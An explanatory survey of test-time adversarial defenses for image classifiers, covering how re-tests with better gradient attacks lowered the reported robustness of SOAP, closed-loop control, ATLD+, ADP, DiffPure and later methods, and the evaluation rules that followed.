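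The harm depends on how well the attacker can steer the purifier. AID-Purifier is deterministic, and its discriminator gives the attacker another network to exploit, which may be why it lost the most accuracy. The hedge defense and contrastive reversal both start from random noise, so the attacker must find a perturbation that works for most possible starting points. In the re-test, such perturbations usually cancelled the defenses' gains without pushing accuracy far below that of the static model.

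## Four defenses for classifiers with little robustness of their own

An image classifier without effective adversarial training gets almost nothing right under a strong attack, so a test-time defense added to it has to supply nearly all the robustness. Four of the nine defenses that Croce and colleagues re-tested were of this kind. Their developers had reported between 50% and 70% accuracy under attack, but the re-test found between 3.7% and 33.7%. Most of the difference came from the re-test's use of better gradients in its attacks. The original tests had mostly attacked the classifier without its defense, or had used a poor approximation of the defense.

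### SOAP and the agreement between two views

Shi and colleagues built SOAP on the idea that if an attack makes a network misclassify an image, it should also make the network worse at other tasks. They trained the network on both classification and a second task that needs no labels, so that changing the image at test time to lower the second task's loss should also lower the classification loss.

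They tried three such tasks: reconstructing the image, predicting how far someone has rotated it, and giving consistent predictions. The last worked best on CIFAR-10. Its loss compares the network's raw class scores *f* for two versions of the image:

$$L_{\text{aux}}(x) = \|f(a_1(x)) - f(a_2(x))\|_2^2$$

At test time, *a₁* leaves the image unchanged so purification can reach every pixel, and *a₂* flips and crops the image. SOAP takes five steps, each moving every pixel value by up to 4/255 in the direction that reduces the disagreement.

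This loss does not favor the correct label. If a network gives both versions of a cat picture the same high score for "dog", the loss is already zero and SOAP leaves the picture unchanged. The defense therefore depends on attacks that happen to disturb the two versions differently.

The attacks in the original tests did. Under a 20-step PGD attack, a small network scored 0.15% without the purification and 51.42% with it. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, with a limit on the overall size of the change, purification raised accuracy from 0% to 73.95%. That attack looks for a change just large enough to flip the label, so SOAP probably had little to undo.

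All these attacks targeted the network without the purification, so they were a poor guide to how robust it was with SOAP. The one-step attack, which slightly outdid the 20-step one on the small network, did better in six of the eight combinations of dataset, network and task that Shi and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For a large network on CIFAR-100, the one-step attack left 31.40% accuracy and the 20-step attack left 37.53%, even though the 20-step attack was better at fooling the undefended network.

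Shi and colleagues tried an attack that used knowledge of the defense. It raised the classification loss while lowering the loss on the second task. This gave the attacker no advantage, so they concluded that SOAP is robust to an informed attacker. But the attack never ran the purification, a flaw it shared with the combined attacks on contrastive reversal and AID-Purifier.

Croce and colleagues ran APGD with BPDA on the whole defense for 1,000 steps. They averaged the gradients over the intermediate images to push the whole path toward a wrong label, whereas BPDA usually takes the gradient only at the final purified image. Accuracy fell to 3.7%. A faulty setup is unlikely to explain the drop, because they used the developers' code and trained network, and a one-step transfer attack left accuracy at 54.5%, close to the original 51.02%.

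### Closed-loop control

Chen, Li and Zhang (2021), in *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Close-loop Control*, treated a network as a system that changes over time, with each layer as one moment. An ordinary network is open-loop, meaning that it follows settings chosen in advance, in this case its weights. A closed-loop system, such as a thermostat, measures its own state and corrects it. The defense does this by measuring how unusual the activations at each layer are and adding offsets to correct them.

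To define "unusual", Chen, Li and Zhang ran clean images through the network and found the main directions in which the activations at each layer vary. A projection *E_t* keeps those directions and discards the rest. The difference between the activations *x_t* and their projection is the reconstruction error. For each new image, the defense looks for the offsets *u_t* that solve

$$\min_{u}\; \sum_{t} \Big( \|E_t(x_t) - x_t\|_2^2 + u_t^{\top} R\, u_t \Big)$$

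The second term, weighted by the matrix *R*, keeps the offsets small. The defense runs the image forward through the network, passes the errors backward, adjusts all the offsets and repeats.

Chen, Li and Zhang also analyzed a simplified network with linear layers that preserve lengths. They split the attacker's perturbation into a part *z*∥ that lies within the main directions and a part *z*⊥ that lies outside them, and proved that the distance between the corrected activations and the clean ones satisfies

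$$\|\bar{x}_t - x_t\|_2^2 = \alpha^{2t}\,\|z_\perp\|_2^2 + \|z_\parallel\|_2^2, \qquad \alpha = \frac{c}{1+c}$$

where *c* is the penalty on large offsets. With *c* = 0.1, one layer reduces the first term to less than 1% of its original size. The second term never shrinks, however many layers there are. Chen, Li and Zhang expected adversarial perturbations to lie mostly outside the main directions, which may be true of attackers who don't know about the defense. By their own formula, an informed attacker should stay inside.

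They partly anticipated this by testing an attack that searches among natural-looking images. With perturbations of up to 8/255, accuracy under this attack was 78% with the defense and 1% without it. They argued that a perturbation that looks normal at the input becomes visible in later layers, where the defense can correct it. But none of their attacks accounted for the offsets.

Their results on CIFAR-10, for a network without adversarial training, were mixed. Under PGD at budgets of 2, 4 and 8/255, the defended network's accuracy was 50%, 31% and 11%, while the undefended network's was 0% at every budget. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, the defended network's accuracy was 75%, 75% and 76%. A larger budget can only help a competent attacker, so accuracy that stays flat as the budget quadruples suggests that the attack is not making full use of its budget.

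#### Were adaptive attacks infeasible?

Chen, Li and Zhang argued that a perturbation defeats the defense only if the reconstruction error is zero at every layer. Ordinary gradient attacks can't guarantee this, and they thought that searching for such a perturbation layer by layer would take an enormous amount of computation.

An attack succeeds if the network gives a wrong label after the correction, whatever the offsets are. Zero reconstruction error everywhere would be enough, since the defense would then have nothing to correct and the network would behave as if undefended, but the attacker doesn't need it. In Chen, Li and Zhang's own results, PGD did not constrain the reconstruction error, yet the defended network mislabeled half the images at 2/255 and 89% at 8/255, compared with about 12% without an attack.

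The attacker doesn't need a compute-heavy search either. Once the defense has chosen its offsets, they are constants added to the activations, so the attacker can easily compute the gradient of the final pass through the network. This gradient is approximate, because it ignores how a change in the image would change the offsets. Croce and colleagues tried it at 2/255, where the defense had done best. In their reproduction, the network scored 34.5% under the original kind of attack, 9.5% when the same 20-step PGD used the new gradient, and 5.6% under a 100-step APGD attack.

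The weak point of this re-test is the reproduction, which started at 34.5% instead of the reported 50%. The published material left out some settings, so Croce and colleagues had to search for ones that worked, and their paper gives the learning rate as 0.005 in one place and 0.001 in another. The original settings might have held up somewhat better. Even so, the attack removed 29 of the 34.5 points with a quarter of the usual budget.

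Because of the resources training required, Croce and colleagues also did not test Chen, Li and Zhang's claim that the defense raised an adversarially trained network's accuracy under PGD at 8/255 from 40% to 46%. That gain comes from attacks that did not account for the offsets, and no defense in the main re-test improved on a robust classifier.

The same group continued this work in *Self-Healing Robust Neural Networks via Closed-Loop Control* (2022). The newer defense still solves a control problem for every image, and the paper examines how to reduce the delay and what robustness the theory can guarantee. It also adds its offsets as before, so an attacker could hold them fixed in the same way.

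### Training on latent distributions and repairing the input

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Model Robustness with Latent Distribution Locally and Globally*, changed both training and inference. They argued that the attacked images used in ordinary adversarial training cluster near the decision boundary and lose the structure of the original data. Their method makes altered images without using the labels. It trains a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish the classifier's internal features for clean images from those for altered images. It then searches for the changes within the budget that make the two sets of features most different. The classifier learns to label the altered images correctly and to make the two sets of features similar again.

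After training, the discriminator helps to repair incoming images. If *D* is its estimate of the probability that someone has altered the image, the defense takes one step to lower it:

$$x_{\text{repaired}} = x - \varepsilon_d\, \operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x \log D(x)\big)$$

Croce and colleagues re-tested a version called ATLD+. It halves the step when *D* is between 0.3 and 0.7, which reduces the damage to clean images. AID-Purifier uses a similar discriminator but takes ten steps.

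The reported accuracy under AutoAttack was 65.07%. Qian and colleagues had good reason to use AutoAttack, since it had cut the accuracy of feature scattering, an earlier label-free training method, from 60.6% to 36.64%. But their other results should have made them doubt the attacks:

- On SVHN, a basic version of the defense scored 85.85% on clean images and 89.07% under a one-step attack. The attack had made the images easier to classify.
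- On CIFAR-10, 20-step PGD with full access to this version left 79.48% accuracy. PGD images made on a smaller, separately trained network left 76.34%, so the attacker did better without access.
- An attack on both the classifier and the discriminator left 80.4%, slightly more than the attack on the classifier alone.

Croce and colleagues also noticed that attacks transferred from the defense's own static model did less damage than attacks transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained model. This suggested that training had obscured the static model's gradients without making it robust, so they attacked it with more restarts and several loss functions. Its accuracy, which had been 65.40% under a 100-step Carlini-Wagner attack, fell to 7.7%.

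They then attacked the complete defense with 100 restarts, and accuracy fell to 12.6%. Their only change to the released code was to let gradients flow through the repair step. The repair added at most about five points of accuracy, and the special training provided far less protection than ordinary adversarial training does.

The paper's October 2022 revision came three months after the re-test appeared at ICML. It reports an even higher figure, 70.60% under AutoAttack, and doesn't cite the re-test. None of the four groups appears to have published a rebuttal.

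### Score-based purification

Yoon and colleagues' defense, ADP, performed best in the re-test. It uses a network trained to approximate the score, which is the gradient of the log-probability of an image:

$$s(x) = \nabla_x \log p(x)$$

The score points in the direction that increases an image's probability fastest. A score network computes this direction for the whole image at once, whereas PixelDefend had to work through an image one color value at a time. The network learns the score by denoising, which means it is given clean images with random noise added and learns which way to move each one to recover the original.

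To purify an image *x′*, ADP adds noise of its own and then follows the score:

$$x_0 = x' + \eta, \quad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I), \qquad x_t = x_{t-1} + \alpha_{t-1}\, s(x_{t-1})$$

Here *α* is a step size that the defense adjusts as it runs. The noise has a standard deviation σ of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, about eight times the attacker's budget of 8/255. Yoon and colleagues expected the noise to drown out the attacker's change and produce the kind of noisy image that the network had learned to clean.

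They added the noise because an earlier version without it had failed. That version scored 76.87% under BPDA, with the purification approximated by the identity, but only 47.6% under SPSA, an attack that has no access to gradients and estimates them from the outputs for many slightly different inputs. SPSA lowered the score by 29 points more than BPDA despite using less information, so the BPDA gradient must have been poor.

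With noise, accuracy was 80.80% under SPSA and 69.71% under BPDA. Yoon and colleagues took this as evidence that noise makes the defense robust. But random noise also makes outputs vary from one query to the next, which interferes with SPSA's gradient estimates. The higher score could have come from robustness or from this interference, and BPDA was still using the approximation that had just failed.

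Croce and colleagues saw that no approximation was necessary, because ADP consists only of forward passes through a score network and a classifier, and standard software can differentiate through both. They ran APGD for ten steps, averaging the gradient of the whole process over 200 noise draws at each step, and accuracy fell to 33.7%.

The two evaluations used similar numbers of gradients. Yoon and colleagues' strongest attack used 1,500 (100 steps with 15 draws each), and Croce and colleagues' attack used 2,000. But Croce and colleagues' gradients accounted for the purification and were far less noisy, because averaging 200 independent draws leaves about 7% of the random error in a single draw, while averaging 15 leaves about 26%.

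### Getting a gradient through an optimization loop

The best attack on each defense handled the test-time computation differently. The table gives accuracies in percent on CIFAR-10.

| Defense | Budget | Static model alone | Developers' figure | Re-test | Gradient used in the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOAP | 8/255 | 0.0 | 51.02 | 3.7 | Average over the intermediate images |
| Closed-loop control | 2/255 | 0.0 | 50 (34.5 when reproduced) | 5.6 | Final pass, with the offsets held fixed |
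| ATLD+ | 8/255 | 7.7 | 65.07 | 12.6 | Passed through the single repair step |
| ADP | 8/255 | 0.0 | 69.71 | 33.7 | Full process, averaged over 200 noise draws |

Suppose a purifier turns the image *x₀* into *x₁*, *x₂* and so on up to *x_T*, which goes to the classifier *f*. Let *J_t* be the matrix of derivatives for step *t*, which records how each pixel value after the step depends on each value before it. By the chain rule, the exact gradient is

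$$g_{\text{full}} = J_1^{\top} J_2^{\top} \cdots J_T^{\top}\; \nabla L(f(x_T), y)$$

BPDA with an identity stand-in leaves out all the matrices, while the attack on SOAP averages gradients from along the path:

$$g_{\text{identity}} = \nabla L(f(x_T), y), \qquad g_{\text{path}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla L(f(x_t), y)$$

Using the identity stand-in means treating the purifier's change as a constant. Holding the offsets fixed in closed-loop control applies the same approximation to hidden layers.

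This can fail when a purifier mixes pixels. In an invented example with two pixels, the purifier replaces *a* with *a* − 0.8*b* and leaves *b* unchanged. The classifier's loss rises by 1 for each unit of the first purified value and by 0.5 for each unit of the second. An attacker using the identity stand-in would therefore raise both pixels. But raising *b* by one unit also lowers the first purified value by 0.8, so the loss changes by 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. With a budget of 8 per pixel, raising both pixels increases the loss by 5.6, while raising *a* and lowering *b* increases it by 10.4.

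Full differentiation avoids such mistakes and is the best choice when every step is smooth and there are few enough steps to handle, as in ADP. But memory use grows with the number of steps, and over many steps the gradient can vanish, as it did in PixelDefend.

An exact gradient can also contain no more information than the identity stand-in. SOAP moves each pixel by a fixed amount, in a direction set by the sign of a gradient. A small change in the image usually leaves all the signs unchanged, so the purifier makes the same change as before and each *J_t* is the identity, apart from pixels that reach the limits of the valid range. The exact gradient therefore contains no information about the larger changes that would flip some signs and alter the purification. Averaging along the path helps because it makes the attack depend less on where the purification ends, since it matters less which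 image reaches the classifier if every image on the path gets a wrong label.

The repair step in ATLD+ also uses only a sign, so backpropagating through it should give almost the same result as treating it as the identity. Errors from this approximation also have little chance to build up over a single step. Closed-loop control is a less obvious case because its offsets change smoothly with the image. The fixed-offset gradient was good enough there, but a more exact one might have lowered the remaining 5.6%.

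The identity stand-in is a sensible first attempt because it takes little compute. But a defense's high score against an attack that uses it is weak evidence of robustness. An attack that needs no gradients is a useful check, as it was for ADP without noise.

### What ADP's 33.7% is worth

ADP improves substantially on the undefended classifier. It does not change the classifier's weights, and its score network can be trained without labels or attacked images, so a developer could in principle add it to a classifier that is too expensive to retrain.

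The 33.7% is still an upper bound, and the attack took only ten steps. Five evaluations of the same attacked images had a standard deviation of 0.54 points, but that reflects ADP's random noise, not how much further a longer attack could lower the figure.

Yoon and colleagues also offered a kind of guarantee. If a classifier gives the same answer for most noisy copies of an image, a theorem guarantees that its averaged answer stays the same for all changes up to a certain overall size:

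$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here *p_A* and *p_B* are the probabilities of the two most common answers, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. This guarantee doesn't help at the budget used in the re-test. A change of 8/255 to all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image has an overall length of about 1.74. With σ = 0.25 and all the remaining probability on one other class, the guarantee covers a change of that length only if *p_A* is within two trillionths of 1. Yoon and colleagues sampled 100 noisy copies per image, far too few to establish that.

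Adversarial training remains the better choice for a developer who can retrain, because it gives more robustness and adds no computation at prediction time. ADP has no clear advantage on natural corruptions either. It raised the undefended classifier's average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 71.89% to 77.45%, mostly because of a large gain on noisy images, but lowered accuracy on weather effects such as snow from 86.23% to 77.98%. Two adversarially trained models averaged 75.63% and 80.40%, although the better one had used extra data.

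Following the score may be part of the problem. *PurSAMERE* (2026) points out that this kind of purification can stop wherever the score is zero, which is not always at a natural image. It may be a saddle point, where probability is at a peak in some directions and a low point in others, or a spurious zero caused by errors in the trained network. The paper proposes minimizing an expected reconstruction error instead. Most work after ADP kept its pattern of adding noise and then removing it but used diffusion models, which usually take many more steps and so make the exact gradient harder to compute.

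## Evaluation rules since 2022 and the defenses that followed them

Croce and colleagues ended their 2022 re-test with six recommendations for testing defenses that adapt at test time. Some later developers have followed most of them and report small gains on robust classifiers, usually between half a point and three points.

### Six steps for testing a defense

Each recommendation guards against an error that had inflated earlier results:

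1. Attack the static model and submit the altered images to the defended one, including those that failed to fool the static model. Use other robust models as sources too. This catches defenses that block attacks without correcting the static model's mistakes, as the anti-adversary layer did. It also avoids sending clean images by accident.
2. Run attacks that need no gradients, such as Square Attack and RayS, on both models. If the defense's lead disappears, it came from uninformative gradients or scores.
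3. Run a strong gradient attack, such as APGD with several losses and restarts, through the whole defense. This catches tests that attacked only the classifier.
4. If the gradient is missing or vanishes, use BPDA and try more than one stand-in for the defense. Otherwise a tester may mistake a stuck attack for a robust model, as happened with PixelDefend.
5. If the defense makes random choices, average the gradients over them or fix the random seed. Otherwise noise in the gradient can pass for robustness.
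6. Design an attack for the particular defense, and check that it does more damage than the general ones. If it does less, as happened with contrastive reversal and AID-Purifier, it is probably pursuing the wrong goal.

The best attack in the re-test differed between defenses, so Croce and colleagues could not offer a standard protocol. The steps can also take a lot of computation. RayS used 10,000 queries per image, which on a defense as slow as SOAP would take as much computation as five million predictions by the static model. Croce and colleagues also wanted developers to weigh any gain in robustness against the computation it requires.

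### What RobustBench admits

RobustBench avoids most of these difficulties by restricting what it lists. Besides barring optimization loops during inference, it requires models to be deterministic and have usable gradients. It explains that defenses that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness. It makes an exception for defenses with provable guarantees. Croce and Hein helped set these rules, but in the 2022 re-test they and their co-authors conceded that the rules may hold back useful work.

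The AutoAttack software warns users when the accuracy it reports may be too high. In such cases, RobustBench invites adaptive attacks and records the lowest accuracy anyone has found.

Even a fixed addition to a network can mislead AutoAttack. MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in a network's internal features, scored 75.28% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. According to RobustBench, APGD with BPDA lowered this to 73.10%, slightly less than the 73.71% that the same network scores without MeanSparse. The RobustBench results for CIFAR-100 follow the same pattern, with 44.78% under AutoAttack, 42.25% under the better attack and 42.66% for the network alone. (The 75.28% that Bunzel gave for the most robust CIFAR-10 model matches the AutoAttack figure.)

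The best static defense on CIFAR-10 has 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% accuracy on clean images. Bartoldson and colleagues trained the network in 2024 with 300 million synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June 2026.

### Planting an adversarial example

In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues compared testing a defense to proving a theorem. A reader can reject a proof by finding an error in it, without showing that the theorem is false. Their binarization test looks for errors of this kind in an evaluation. For each test image, the tester does the following:

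1. Sample two groups of altered images, one well inside the perturbation budget and one exactly at its edge. Add the original image to the inner group.
2. Run both groups through the network and record the features that reach the last layer.
3. Replace the last layer with a new one, trained to tell the two groups apart. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the original attack on this new classifier, starting from the original image.

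Every sampled image at the edge is now an adversarial example for the original, so the attack should find one. The tester also tries about as many random changes as the attack makes queries. If these often succeed, the test is too easy to be informative. The new layer's scores cover the same range as the old one's, so an attack that failed because of very large or very small scores should fail again.

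Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defenses, three of which try to detect and reject attacked images. An attack that ignores the detector might pass the ordinary version of the test, so for those three the researchers added a version in which the attack has to find an image that the detector rejects. The original evaluations of 11 defenses failed the test. Other researchers had already broken nine of these defenses, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. The stronger attacks that broke the defenses passed the test.

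The test should work for many purifiers if the tester purifies the sampled images before training the new layer. But a purifier that erases small differences may leave the two groups with nearly the same features, and then no layer can separate them. Replacing the last layer also changes DENT itself, because DENT adapts by making that layer's predictions more confident. Zimmermann and colleagues expected unusual defenses to need their own versions of the test.

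### Removing weak directions from the last layer

Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Feature Inference*, tried to improve trained classifiers without slowing them down. (An earlier version of the paper was called *Fast Adaptive Test-Time Defense with Robust Features*.) Their method, RFI, finds the main directions *u_i* in which the features entering the last layer vary across the training images. It then scores each direction for each class *c*:

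$$s_c(u_i) = \lambda_i\,(\beta_c^{\top} u_i)^2$$

Here λ_i measures how much the features vary along the direction, and β_c contains the last layer's weights for the class. The method keeps the *K* highest-scoring directions for each class and removes the others from the weights. The idea is that directions with little natural variation help little in classifying ordinary images, but an attacker can still exploit them.

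Developers make this change once, before deployment, so the result is simply another static model. It takes no longer to run than the original.

Singh and colleagues supported the method with a lower bound on robustness for a simplified model. But in the version used in the experiments, no direction has a negative score, so the bound is highest when the method removes nothing. The theory gives a reason to keep some directions before others, but whether removing the rest helps has to be tested experimentally.

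On the Carmon model, RFI raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 59.53% to 60.72%, or to 61.02% with the best *K*. On a CIFAR-100 model, it raised accuracy from 31.08% to 31.29%, or to 31.91% with the best *K*. AutoAttack is a reasonable test of RFI because RFI has no loop and no randomness.

The results on smaller networks are harder to trust. A 40-step PGD attack left one adversarially trained network with 40.01% accuracy, but images made to attack the RFI version of that network left the original with only 3.92%. Singh and colleagues took this as a sign that RFI is the stronger model. It also means that successful perturbations existed for nearly all the images on which the direct PGD attack had failed. PGD is therefore too unreliable to measure RFI's gains of one to two points on these networks.

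Singh and colleagues also built an adaptive version that recomputes the directions from the test images. Under attacks transferred from the original models, the fixed version did better on three of four adversarially trained networks. On the network trained with the TRADES method, for example, the fixed version scored 54.33% and the adaptive one 53.58%. Singh and colleagues asked whether a defense needs to adapt to individual images.

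### Masking neurons

Kulkarni and Weng (2024), in *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, started from an observation about successful attacks. These attacks weaken the neurons that matter most for the correct class and strengthen those that matter for the wrong one. Their defense tries to limit this shift by running the network twice:

1. Add a little random noise to the image and run the network to get a provisional label.
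2. Run the network again on the image without noise. In the layer before the output, keep only the neurons most important to the provisional label and set the rest to zero.

On CIFAR-10, the defense keeps 50 of the 512 or 640 neurons in that layer. Kulkarni and Weng ranked the neurons in advance using two methods. One switches off each neuron in turn and measures how far the class's score falls. The other uses CLIP to find neurons that respond to images matching the class name. Each prediction takes twice as long as the static model's.

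Kulkarni and Weng followed the 2022 recommendations closely. They ran three attacks on the defended model (AutoAttack, RayS, and APGD with gradients averaged over 20 random draws) and transferred six more from the static model. They counted an image as correct only if the defended model classified it correctly under all nine attacks. For the transferred APGD attacks, they submitted the most harmful image found, even when it had not fooled the static model.

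The table compares RFI, neuron masking and MeanSparse on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, with accuracies in percent. Each defense has a different static model, so the gains are more comparable than the scores.

| Addition | Static model alone | With the addition, AutoAttack | With the addition, strongest test | Prediction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFI (*K* = 10) | 59.53 | 60.72 | AutoAttack only | 1× |
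| Neuron masking, CLIP ranking | 56.12 | 60.26 | 57.46 | 2× |
| Neuron masking, switch-off ranking | 56.12 | 59.61 | 57.88 | 2× |
| MeanSparse | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 | not listed |

Neuron masking gained less under the broader test than under AutoAttack, by about two thirds for the CLIP ranking and about half for the switch-off ranking. The gains under the broader test were 0.9 to 1.8 points across the CIFAR-10 models, 0.6 to 3.0 on CIFAR-100 and 0.6 to 0.9 on ImageNet. The CIFAR tests used all 10,000 test images, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the CIFAR gains.

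These gains depend entirely on the noise in the first run. Without it, masking scored up to 59.00% under AutoAttack but 56.12% under all nine attacks, the same as the static model. Kulkarni and Weng had expected this because, if the provisional label is wrong, masking keeps the neurons that support it, so an image that fools the static model also fools the defense.

The nine attacks may also have missed a weakness in the noisy version. The defense multiplies the first run's scores by 100 before choosing which neurons to keep, so a lead of 0.5 becomes a lead of 50. Small changes in the image then hardly affect the choice, so gradients through the whole defense give an attacker almost no information about how to change the provisional label. The transferred attacks target that label, but on the static model without noise.

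A better attack would target the first run with its noise included. Kulkarni and Weng's results suggest this would work, because adding noise to the static model without masking raised its accuracy by only 0.02 points, to 56.14%. Transferring the images from that test to the full defense might remove much of the remaining gain. Nobody appears to have independently re-tested neuron masking or RFI since.

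Kulkarni and Weng re-tested three older defenses (the hedge defense, the stable neural ODE and the anti-adversary layer) on three new static models. The defenses changed accuracy by between −0.40 and +0.50 points, which agrees with the 2022 re-test. Singh and colleagues tested the stable neural ODE and the anti-adversary layer on the Carmon model and found that both lowered its accuracy under AutoAttack.

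Switching to a better static model gives a much larger gain. Bartoldson and colleagues' network scores 14 points higher than the Carmon model, but it is also much bigger, and a rough calculation from its depth and width suggests that it uses about ten times as much computation per prediction. A fair test would therefore compare a defended model with a static model that has the same computing budget, which is stricter than comparing it only with the network the defense was built on.

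Not all newer work tests mainly against informed attackers. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes SAFER, a wrapper that stabilizes adaptation methods such as Tent by using several randomly altered views of each image. Its main tests use transfer attacks, in which the attacker prepares images on a separate model and never uses the deployed one. Without SAFER, Tent's accuracy falls to 4.98% under a PGD attack of this kind and to 2.69% under AutoAttack. The paper also reports an EOT attack designed for SAFER, but it claims robustness only to transfer attacks.

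### Could the attacker pay more than the defender?

Croce and colleagues suggested that the slowness of these defenses could become a strength if the defender's extra computation forced even more on the attacker. But slowing down predictions isn't enough. Suppose a defense makes each prediction *r* times slower. If an attack on it needs *N* steps with *E* random draws each, and an attack on the static model needs *N₀* steps, then roughly

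$$\frac{\text{cost of attacking the defended model}}{\text{cost of attacking the static model}} \approx r \cdot \frac{N E}{N_0}$$

The factor *r* multiplies the defender's and the attacker's compute equally. The attacker's compute grows by more than the defender's only if the defense also forces the attack to use more steps or more draws. A transfer attack avoids the factor *r* because the attacker never runs the defense. For example, the anti-adversary layer makes predictions eight times slower but adds no compute to an attack made on the static model.

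ADP may be a more favorable case. The re-test used 2,000 gradient computations per image against it, while about 20 are often enough for a classifier without adversarial training. By this estimate, the attacker's compute rises 100 times more than the defender's. However, Croce and colleagues were looking for a strong attack, rather than the one that needs the least compute to work.

To show that a defense gives a real advantage, someone would have to measure the computation needed per successful attack, with and without the defense, using the most efficient attack available. They would then have to compare the increase with the extra computation the defender uses on all inputs, most of which are harmless. The result also depends on whether an attacker can submit the same successful image many times, since they would have to compute it only once. Nobody appears to have made this comparison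 for an image classifier that was already robust.

*Test-time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost* (Yeh, Yu and Lu, 2024) presents a defense designed to make attacks take longer. The defense purifies each image along two linked paths through a diffusion model, so the attacker has to compute gradients through both. It was compared with DiffPure, a diffusion purifier with one path. With BPDA and EOT, the attack took 593 seconds per image against DiffPure and 6,881 against the new defense, while accuracy hardly differed (80.92% and 81.25%). With PGD and EOT, attack time rose from 3,633 to 22,722 seconds and accuracy from 46.88% to 53.12%, which would be 30 and 34 correct answers out of 64.

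The comparison gives no prediction times, so it doesn't show whether the defense adds more computation for the attacker or the defender. Six hours of computing might deter an attacker who needs thousands of images, but probably not one who needs a single image. Yeh and colleagues also reported 93.75% accuracy under DiffAttack, an attack designed for diffusion purifiers. They explained that DiffAttack targets only one of the defense's two paths, so the result mainly shows the attack was not adapted to the defense. They acknowledged that their figures may overestimate robustness because the attacks use approximate gradients.

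Theory offers some support for the idea. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) studied a defense called Counter-Attack, which attacks every incoming image and flags it if any change within ε alters the label. An attacker limited to changes within ε can't get past a perfect version of this check, because the original image is within ε of the altered one and the check will find it. Marro and Lombardi proved that, in the worst case, getting past the check with larger changes belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe to be harder than the class containing the check.

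A worst-case proof is weak evidence of how hard a typical network is to attack. The defense also gives no answer for any image it flags, and on Bartoldson and colleagues' network it would flag at least 20% of ordinary images, since attacks can change the network's correct answers on that many. A perfect check is also very slow. In related experiments on exact attacks, Marro and Lombardi needed about 45,000 core-hours for networks with at most about 80,000 parameters.

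In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) proved a more direct result about computing after the input arrives. They constructed a task with many valid answers per question, using encryption to hide a long computation. Under their cryptographic assumptions, a defender who uses about √*S* operations to answer can withstand attackers who use about *S*. If *S* is a trillion, the defender needs roughly a million operations, ignoring smaller factors. No defender with the same training budget can do as well by publishing a fixed model of limited size.

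Their theorem for classification is less encouraging for test-time defenses. For every learnable classification task, at least one side can win if it has roughly the square of the other's resources. Either a defender can publish a fixed model that withstands or detects attacks from all such weaker attackers, or an attacker can beat all such weaker defenders, even those that compute after seeing the input. The theorem does not settle whether adaptation helps when the two sides have similar resources.

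Researchers have also tested extra computation in models that reason before answering. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) treats the amount of reasoning as a measure of the defender's strength. However, *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that attacks still succeeded at a high rate on a set of strongly attacked images, even with more reasoning. It also found that extra computation helped more on the same images when adversarial training had already made the underlying model more robust. If this also held for image classifiers, test-time computation would help most when added to robust static models, but the 2022 re-test found no gain on those models. The attacked images were prepared in advance, so these experiments don't show how much more effort an attacker would need to overcome the extra reasoning.

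## Purification with diffusion models and its re-tests, 2022–2026

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, July 2022) introduced DiffPure, a purifier that seemed to be an exception to the results of Croce and colleagues' re-test, which was presented at the same conference. Nie, Guo and colleagues reported that DiffPure raised the robust accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier from 0% to 70.64%, higher than any adversarially trained model of the same design in their comparison. Later tests with better gradients measured between 42% and 49%. Accuracy is lower still if an attacker can submit the same image several times.

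### How DiffPure works

A diffusion model is an image generator that has learned to remove noise from images. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise in many small steps. DiffPure starts it partway through, from a noisy version of the incoming image:

1. Add random noise to the image, up to the level of a chosen time *t\**. Time 0 means no noise, and time 1 means almost nothing but noise. For the main CIFAR-10 result, Nie and colleagues used 0.1.
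2. Run the denoising process from *t\** back to 0. At the setting of 0.1 this takes 100 steps, each of which also adds a little fresh noise.
3. Classify the result with the ordinary classifier.

The first step computes

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\;\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

where *x_a* is the attacked image and α falls from 1 toward 0 as *t\** increases. At 0.1, α is about 0.9 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32, with pixel values running from −1 to 1. On that scale, the attacker's budget of 8/255 is only about 0.06.

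Nie and colleagues argued that the noise overwhelms the attacker's change. They proved that as the noise increases, the distribution of noisy attacked images gets steadily closer to that of noisy clean images, so denoising should give much the same result for both. But noise also hides the object, and in their tests, accuracy on clean images fell as *t\** rose, while accuracy under attack first rose and then fell.

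The proof gives the direction of the effect but not its size at the noise level they used. An attacker's coordinated changes add up across pixels more than random noise does. In a linear unit that sums 3,072 pixel values with weights of 1 or −1, the attacker can shift the sum by about 180, while the noise typically shifts it by about 18. The noise therefore hides the change in any one pixel but not in the sum, so how well the defense works depends heavily on what the denoising network does with the change that remains.

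A second theorem limits how far the purified image can be from the clean one:

$$\|\hat{x}(0) - x\| \;\le\; \|\epsilon_a\| + \sqrt{e^{2\gamma}-1}\;C_\delta + \gamma\, C_s$$

Here ε_a is the attacker's change, γ grows with *t\**, and the two constants *C* are positive. The limit is never smaller than the attacker's change, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that purification removes any of it.

### Why it was hard to attack

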